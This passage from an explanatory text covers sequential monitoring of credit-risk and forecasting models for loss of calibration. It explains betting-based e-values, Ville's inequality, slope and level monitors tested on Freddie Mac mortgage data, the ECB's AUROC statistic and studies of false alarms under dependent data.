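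For a lender that makes 1,000 loans a year and learns each outcome a year later, d is 1,000. After 10,000 loans, the bound is about 0.118 instead of 0.018. The long-run guarantee still holds, but a recession could affect about 1,000 predictions before the lender learned the outcome of the first affected loan.

The method cannot learn from a case if nobody checks the outcome, as when a hospital acts on a model's single answers without a pathologist's review. The hospital could have a pathologist check a random tenth of all cases and update the level only after those checks. The bound would then apply to the checked cases, which represent the rest because the hospital chose them at random. But 10,000 patients would give only 1,000 updates, and with γ = 0.005 the bound would be 0.18.

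## Monitoring loan-risk models for loss of calibration

A lender that groups its scores into ten bins can prove that every output is within 0.073 of the true default rate, but the proof no longer applies when the economy changes. Adaptive methods handle change by adjusting their outputs after each outcome. A lender that keeps its model fixed between reviews instead needs an alarm for loss of calibration. The alarm should come with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, because staff will learn to ignore it if they are frequent.

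### Why repeated tests end in a false alarm

Suppose a lender tests the calibration of its loan-default model every month at the 5% significance level. A well-calibrated model fails each test 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 46% after a year and 95% after five years. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) calls this a fundamental trap for anyone who monitors a model indefinitely. Pooling all loans since launch before each test delays the false alarm but doesn't prevent it, because the pooled test statistic keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed significance threshold.

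*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) simulates an analyst who computes a fresh 95% interval for one property of a sound model every month for three years. In about 85% of runs, at least one of the 36 intervals excludes the true value. The analyst could divide the 5% error rate among the 36 tests, as in the correction for trying several thresholds on a language model, but that requires knowing the number of tests in advance, and monitoring has no planned end.

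### A bet against the model

The alternative is to measure evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the model. Suppose the model gives every loan a 2% chance of default, and the gambler suspects that the true rate is 4%. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets all of it on each loan in turn. A default multiplies the stake by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and a repaid loan multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 ≈ 0.98. If the model is right, the average multiplier is

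0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1,

so the bet is fair and the gambler can't expect to profit. An e-value is any quantity that, like this stake, is never negative and averages at most 1 if the model is right.

The model predicts 20 defaults in 1,000 loans. If 40 occur, a stake of 1 grows to about 2,800, and if 20 occur, it shrinks to about 0.002. The lender raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a failure probability of 5%. For the stake to be at least 20 after 1,000 loans, at least 34 of them must have defaulted.

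Ville's inequality states that, if the model is right, the stake ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α, however long the lender watches. Take α = 5%, and suppose the gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. Since every bet is fair, the average final stake can't exceed the starting stake of 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 5%, those cases alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1. The lender can therefore check the stake after every loan and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

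The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor detects a bad model. If the true rate is 4%, the stake takes about 380 loans on average to reach 20. If it is 3%, it takes about 3,800. Below about 2.9%, the stake shrinks in the long run, so the monitor will probably never raise an alarm if the true rate is 2.5%. The lender can split the initial stake among bets on several rates, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. With four equal parts, the winning part has to grow 80-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about 175 more loans if the true rate is 4%.

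A long period without problems also slows detection. After 10,000 loans that default at the predicted rate, the gambler has almost nothing left, and if the default rate then jumped to 4%, it would take about 8,400 more loans to raise an alarm. Many monitors therefore start a new bet every month and add up the stakes. The usual guarantee for this sum is weaker. With a threshold of 20, it ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

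### Defaults that come in waves

The bet on each loan is fair only if that loan has a 2% chance of default given everything that has happened so far. Loans that depend on the same economy can violate this condition even if the model is right on average. Suppose the default rate is 1% in nine years out of ten and 11% in the other, for an average of 2%. In a bad year, 1,000 loans produce about 110 defaults, which pushes the stake well past 20. The chance of an alarm in the first year alone is therefore about 10%, twice the 5% limit that Ville's inequality would set for all time if the bets were fair.

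Supervisors face the same difficulty when they test the default probabilities that banks use to calculate capital requirements. The standard binomial test treats defaults as independent. With 1,000 loans and a forecast of 2%, it rejects the model if 29 or more borrowers default, which would happen in every bad year of the example. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, compares test results for European banks under different assumptions. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the binomial test classed 16.7% of exposures to small and medium-sized companies as miscalibrated, but this fell to about 3% under realistic assumptions. Dependence between defaults probably explains much of the difference.

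### Which loans, given how many

Xu's method removes the effect of good and bad months by ignoring how many events occur and betting only on which loans have them. The paper applies the method to mortgage prepayments, which surge when interest rates fall and borrowers refinance, but the mathematics is the same for defaults.

The method describes each month's prepayments with the logistic curve used in Platt scaling. The log-odds of prepayment are α + β × (the model's log-odds), where α is the intercept, not a failure probability, and β is the slope. If the model's probabilities are right, α is 0 and β is 1. A refinancing wave raises α, while a weaker link between scores and outcomes lowers β.

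Suppose one loan has predicted odds of 0.04, another has odds of 0.01, and exactly one of them prepays. If the slope is 1, the probability that the first loan is the one that prepays is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 80%. If a fall in rates triples the odds of both loans to 0.12 and 0.03, the intercept changes but the probability is still 80%. With a slope of 0.5, the ratio between the odds is 2 instead of 4, and the probability falls to 67%. Knowing which loan prepaid therefore helps estimate the slope but not the intercept.

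For a month with m prepayments, let T be the sum of the log-odds of the loans that prepaid. Given m, the probability of that particular set of loans is

exp(βT) / Z(β),

where Z(β) adds up the same exponential over every possible set of m loans. The intercept cancels because it multiplies the probability of every set of m loans by the same factor. The gambler's multiplier for the month is this probability under a lower slope divided by the probability under the slope being tested. In the example with two loans, a bet on a slope of 0.5 against a slope of 1 multiplies the stake by 0.83 if the first loan prepays and by 1.67 if the second does, which is fair at odds of 80 to 20.

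This bet stays fair when a shock multiplies every borrower's odds by the same factor, but a shock to one region or employer can make it unfair, because the method assumes that loans are independent once the month's intercept is fixed. The effect was small in simulations with moderate group shocks, where a version with monthly restarts and a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate had actual rates between 3.6% and 6.4%.

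### Results on American mortgages

Xu used public data from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders. The data cover 1.3 million loans issued from 1999 to 2024. Xu retrained one boosted-tree model every January and kept other versions frozen from a given year. The monitors checked 20,000 loans a month, first from 2004 to 2015 and then from 2016 to August 2025. Xu held back the second period until the analysis was settled.

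At the start, the slope of the boosted-tree model was only 0.759, so a loan with four times another's predicted odds really had about 2.9 times its odds. Xu set the alarm boundary at 0.646, which corresponds to about 2.4 times. Three monitors ran side by side:

- **Slope below the boundary.** A single running bet, never restarted, tests whether the slope has fallen below 0.646. Its chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%.
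- **Change in slope.** For each start month, the monitor computes the range of slopes that fit the data since then. It signals when no slope lies in all the ranges.
- **Level.** Bets restarted each month test whether the intercept is more than 0.10 from zero, which is an error of about 10% in the odds.

In the second period, the level monitor first signalled in January 2018 for both the retrained model and the one frozen in 2015, and it was above its threshold in about 60% of months. The change monitor signalled a fall in the frozen model's slope in April 2018, but the slope bet never reached 20 for either model. These two results are consistent, because the frozen model's slope for the whole period was about 0.76, well above the boundary. The results suggest that the bank often needed to correct the level of its predictions but had less reason to rebuild the model.

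In a supplementary run, the change monitor also signalled a rise in the retrained model's slope in August 2019. Over the full period, however, Xu found that the slope averaged 0.954 before the alarm and 0.927 afterwards, a slight fall. The direction of an alarm is therefore not always reliable. In the first period, an alarm for the retrained model came in the month of its first January refit, and a change in the scale of the scores can trigger an alarm by itself.

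The evidence for the method is weaker than these results suggest. Some of Xu's preregistered predictions failed, including one that a slope alarm would sound for the frozen model in the second period. Xu also chose the running bet as the main test after seeing the results. The earlier choice, with monthly restarts, took a median of 45 months in simulations to detect a fall in the slope from 1 to 0.55. A conventional chart of accumulated errors took 16 months, but it gave an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the level had changed.

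The 5% guarantee also assumes a logistic curve, so it is not distribution-free. For the retrained model in the second period, tests at the 5% level rejected that shape in 19 of 116 months, compared with about 6 expected by chance. The departures from it were small.

### The European Central Bank's statistic

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks, and its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) set out what those banks report about their credit-risk models. Xu compares the slope monitors with an ECB statistic based on the AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank the loans. The statistic is the difference between the current AUROC and its value when the bank developed the model, divided by the Hanley–McNeil standard error, an estimate of sampling error.

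Judging the model by this statistic assumes that loans are independent when estimating sampling error. It also assumes that a sound model's AUROC stays at its original value, but the AUROC depends on the borrowers as well as the model. If a bank tightened its lending to accept only applicants with a risk between 1% and 2%, the AUROC would fall even if every score were exactly right. Conversely, doubling all of a model's log-odds would ruin its calibration without changing the AUROC.

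To see why the statistic changes, Xu kept each month's real loans and number of prepayments, but redrew which loans prepaid as if the slope had stayed at 0.759. The table shows how much of each statistic's month-to-month variation these redraws did not explain. The frozen model is the 2003 version in the first period and the 2015 version in the second.

| Monthly statistic | Retrained, 2004–2015 | Frozen, 2004–2015 | Retrained, 2016–2025 | Frozen, 2016–2025 |
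|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 22% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ECB statistic | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Estimated slope | 62% | 76% | 53% | 84% |

Nearly all the movement in the ECB statistic could have occurred without a change in the slope, partly because the statistic's estimate of sampling error varies with the number of prepayments, so a refinancing wave moves the statistic directly. The comparison is exploratory and has wide margins of error. It measures variation, not how often the ECB's test would have raised a false alarm or missed a real problem.

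A bank can estimate the slope without Xu's method by refitting the logistic curve each month, which gave slopes within 0.0014 of Xu's on the two main development runs. Conditioning on the count is useful because it makes the monthly bets fair whatever the intercept, so the bank can multiply them over years and still apply Ville's inequality.

### Detecting any change in calibration

Xu's monitors test for particular kinds of failure, whereas Farran's PITMonitor tests for any change in calibration. PITMonitor works with models that forecast a whole distribution, and it records the percentile of each outcome within its forecast distribution. For a calibrated model, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100, while an overconfident model has too many near the ends.

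1. Rank each new percentile among all those seen so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, by the symmetry argument behind conformal prediction.
2. Bet that the new rank will fall where earlier ranks have been most common.
3. Start a new bet with each outcome, giving later bets smaller stakes so that all the stakes together never exceed 1.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 20.

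Because the stakes add up to at most 1, Ville's inequality applies to the total, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. But later bets have to multiply their stakes by more to raise an alarm. A bet that starts at the 2,500th outcome needs to multiply its stake by about 125 million to raise one on its own.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with a change after 2,500 outcomes. It gave a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 outcomes for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for a change that began in one part of the data and spread in stages. ADWIN, a standard drift detector, had average delays of 27, 27 and 115 outcomes, and gave false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. PITMonitor's advantage is a proven guarantee over an unlimited stream, which ADWIN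 lacks.

A lender should expect longer delays than these. Defaults are rare yes-or-no events, so each loan's outcome provides much less information than each numerical outcome in Farran's test.

PITMonitor also does not detect miscalibration that was there from the start. If a model has always predicted half the true default rate, its percentiles follow the same uneven pattern throughout, so there is no change to detect. The monitor can also raise an alarm when calibration improves. Because new outcomes join the record used for ranking, a change gradually starts to look normal, and the monitor may never detect it if it doesn't do so soon enough.

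### Deciding what should count as a failure

A lender has to decide which departures from calibration matter before it can choose a bet. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) divides the design of a test into four choices: the form of the forecasts, the measure of error, the definition of acceptable calibration, and the testing procedure. Valentin recommends ordinary p-values for a single check on a fixed sample and e-values for continuous monitoring.

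Whether a model passes a calibration test can depend on how acceptable calibration is defined. Valentin tested a year of daily temperature forecasts that were slightly biased. They failed a test for any departure from calibration (p = 0.001) but passed a one-sided test that rejects only overconfidence. A lender worried about losses might likewise test only for default rates above the forecast and accept a model that overestimates defaults.

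Valentin also recommends a tolerance, because with enough data a test will reject any model that is only approximately right. To make the gambler's bet tolerate true default rates up to 2.5%, the lender calculates the multipliers using 2.5% instead of the model's 2%. A default then multiplies the stake by 1.6 and a repaid loan by about 0.985, and the bet is fair or unfavourable at every rate up to 2.5%. With 40 defaults in 1,000 loans, the stake grows to about 50 instead of 2,800, which is still enough for an alarm.

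Valentin suggests that when outcomes arrive in sequence, dependence is typically weak enough for tests of the percentiles to remain valid. A study published the same year found a case in real forecasts where dependence was strong enough to make a monitor useless.

### Alarms in 135 of 135 runs

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested a monitor that, like PITMonitor, ranks each new result against earlier ones and bets that the ranks are unevenly distributed. The monitor tracked the errors of three forecasting models on five real data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. A small add-on corrected each model's forecasts as outcomes arrived, and it adapted faster when the monitor raised an alarm.

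The researchers ran three versions of the system, each with three random seeds, on data with no deliberately added errors. The monitor raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms in each of the 135 runs. If its assumptions had held, Ville's inequality would have limited the expected number of runs with an alarm to about 7.

Real data can drift, so some of these alarms may have been justified. Han and Qu therefore ran two controls:

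| What the monitor received | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Independent random errors, without the forecasting system | At most 1 of 60 |
| Errors from the full system on artificial data with no drift | 60 of 60 |

The first control shows that the betting procedure itself works. The second shows that the full system produces errors that aren't exchangeable, even when nothing in the outside world changes. Han and Qu don't isolate the cause, but there are two obvious candidates. The add-on keeps learning, so its later errors differ from its earlier ones. Each forecast also covers the next 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their outcomes.

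The alarms also did harm. Repeated alarms before a brief disturbance in the weather data made the add-on adapt so aggressively that one model's peak error was 12 times what it would have been without the monitor. The other two models failed outright in all six runs of the full system. Replacing the monitor with another type designed to detect changes didn't help, since it also gave alarms in all 135 runs.

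Han and Qu advise developers to test the monitor on clean data before relying on it, using the exact system they will deploy and running it for as long as they will use it. They also advise publishing the number of alarms on clean data and checking the errors for dependence. Such a test is better at showing that a monitor is broken than that it works. For example, one alarm in 60 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of nearly 8%.

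A lender could create clean data by keeping its real scores and drawing artificial defaults from the model's own probabilities. If the draws are independent, though, the test will miss the effect of defaults that come in waves, so the artificial data should include good and bad years that affect many loans at once. The test should also include any scheduled retraining. Xu ran part of this kind of test, redrawing which loans prepaid while keeping the real monthly counts. With a constant slope, the change monitor gave false alarms in about 6% of the redrawn histories for the retrained model from 2004 to 2015.

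### What silence leaves open

A monitor that passes this test can still fail to raise an alarm when the model is wrong. Valentin tried one on a simulated robot whose tracking software ignored a steady drift in the robot's movement. The software was wrong in every run, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 9 of 20 runs with the largest drift and in none with the smallest. In one of Xu's simulations, shuffling a fifth of the scores among the loans never triggered the restarted slope monitor.

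A lender can learn more by reporting every value that the bets have not ruled out. Xu computes such a range for the slope, and if the slope is constant, there is at least a 95% probability that the range contains it at every check. A narrow range is evidence that the slope is close to a particular value, while a wide one means there is too little data to tell. In simulations with a true slope of 0.9, ruling out a slope of 1 took a median of 2 months with 50,000 loans and 26 months with 2,000. Defaults are usually rarer than prepayments. A lender with 2,000 loans and a 2% annual default rate would have about three defaults a month, and Xu's slope monitor ignores months with fewer than five events.

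Even a large range of loans can't show whether the model is calibrated on the most recent ones, because defaults become known late. Banks commonly count a loan as in default when a payment is 90 days overdue, one of the criteria that iason lists in a summary of European rules. If the model predicts default within a year, the lender has to wait the full year to know that a borrower has not defaulted. The lender can't settle the bets on early defaults while leaving the others open, because the gambler would then collect the wins before paying for the losses.

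One-year forecasts made in January and February overlap by 11 months, so the lender makes the second before it knows the outcome of the first, and multiplying the two bets may not be fair. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) addresses this problem for inflation forecasts made up to a year ahead. Its method keeps 12 separate stakes, one for the forecasts made in each calendar month, so that each bet is settled before the next one in its series begins. The lender records the highest value each stake has reached and averages the 12. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the average has to reach about 135 instead of 20.

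Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a year and the default rate on new loans doubles from 2% to 4%. If the loans were independent, a fresh bet would need about 380 loans to raise an alarm, which is four and a half months of lending, plus the year's wait for outcomes. The alarm would come nearly 17 months after the change, by which time the lender would have made about 1,400 loans at twice the predicted risk. With 12 separate stakes, each would be bet on only about 83 loans a year, and the alarm would probably take several years. Forecasting default one month at a time would shorten the wait for outcomes to little more than the 90 days, but a year's lending would then produce only about three defaults a month.
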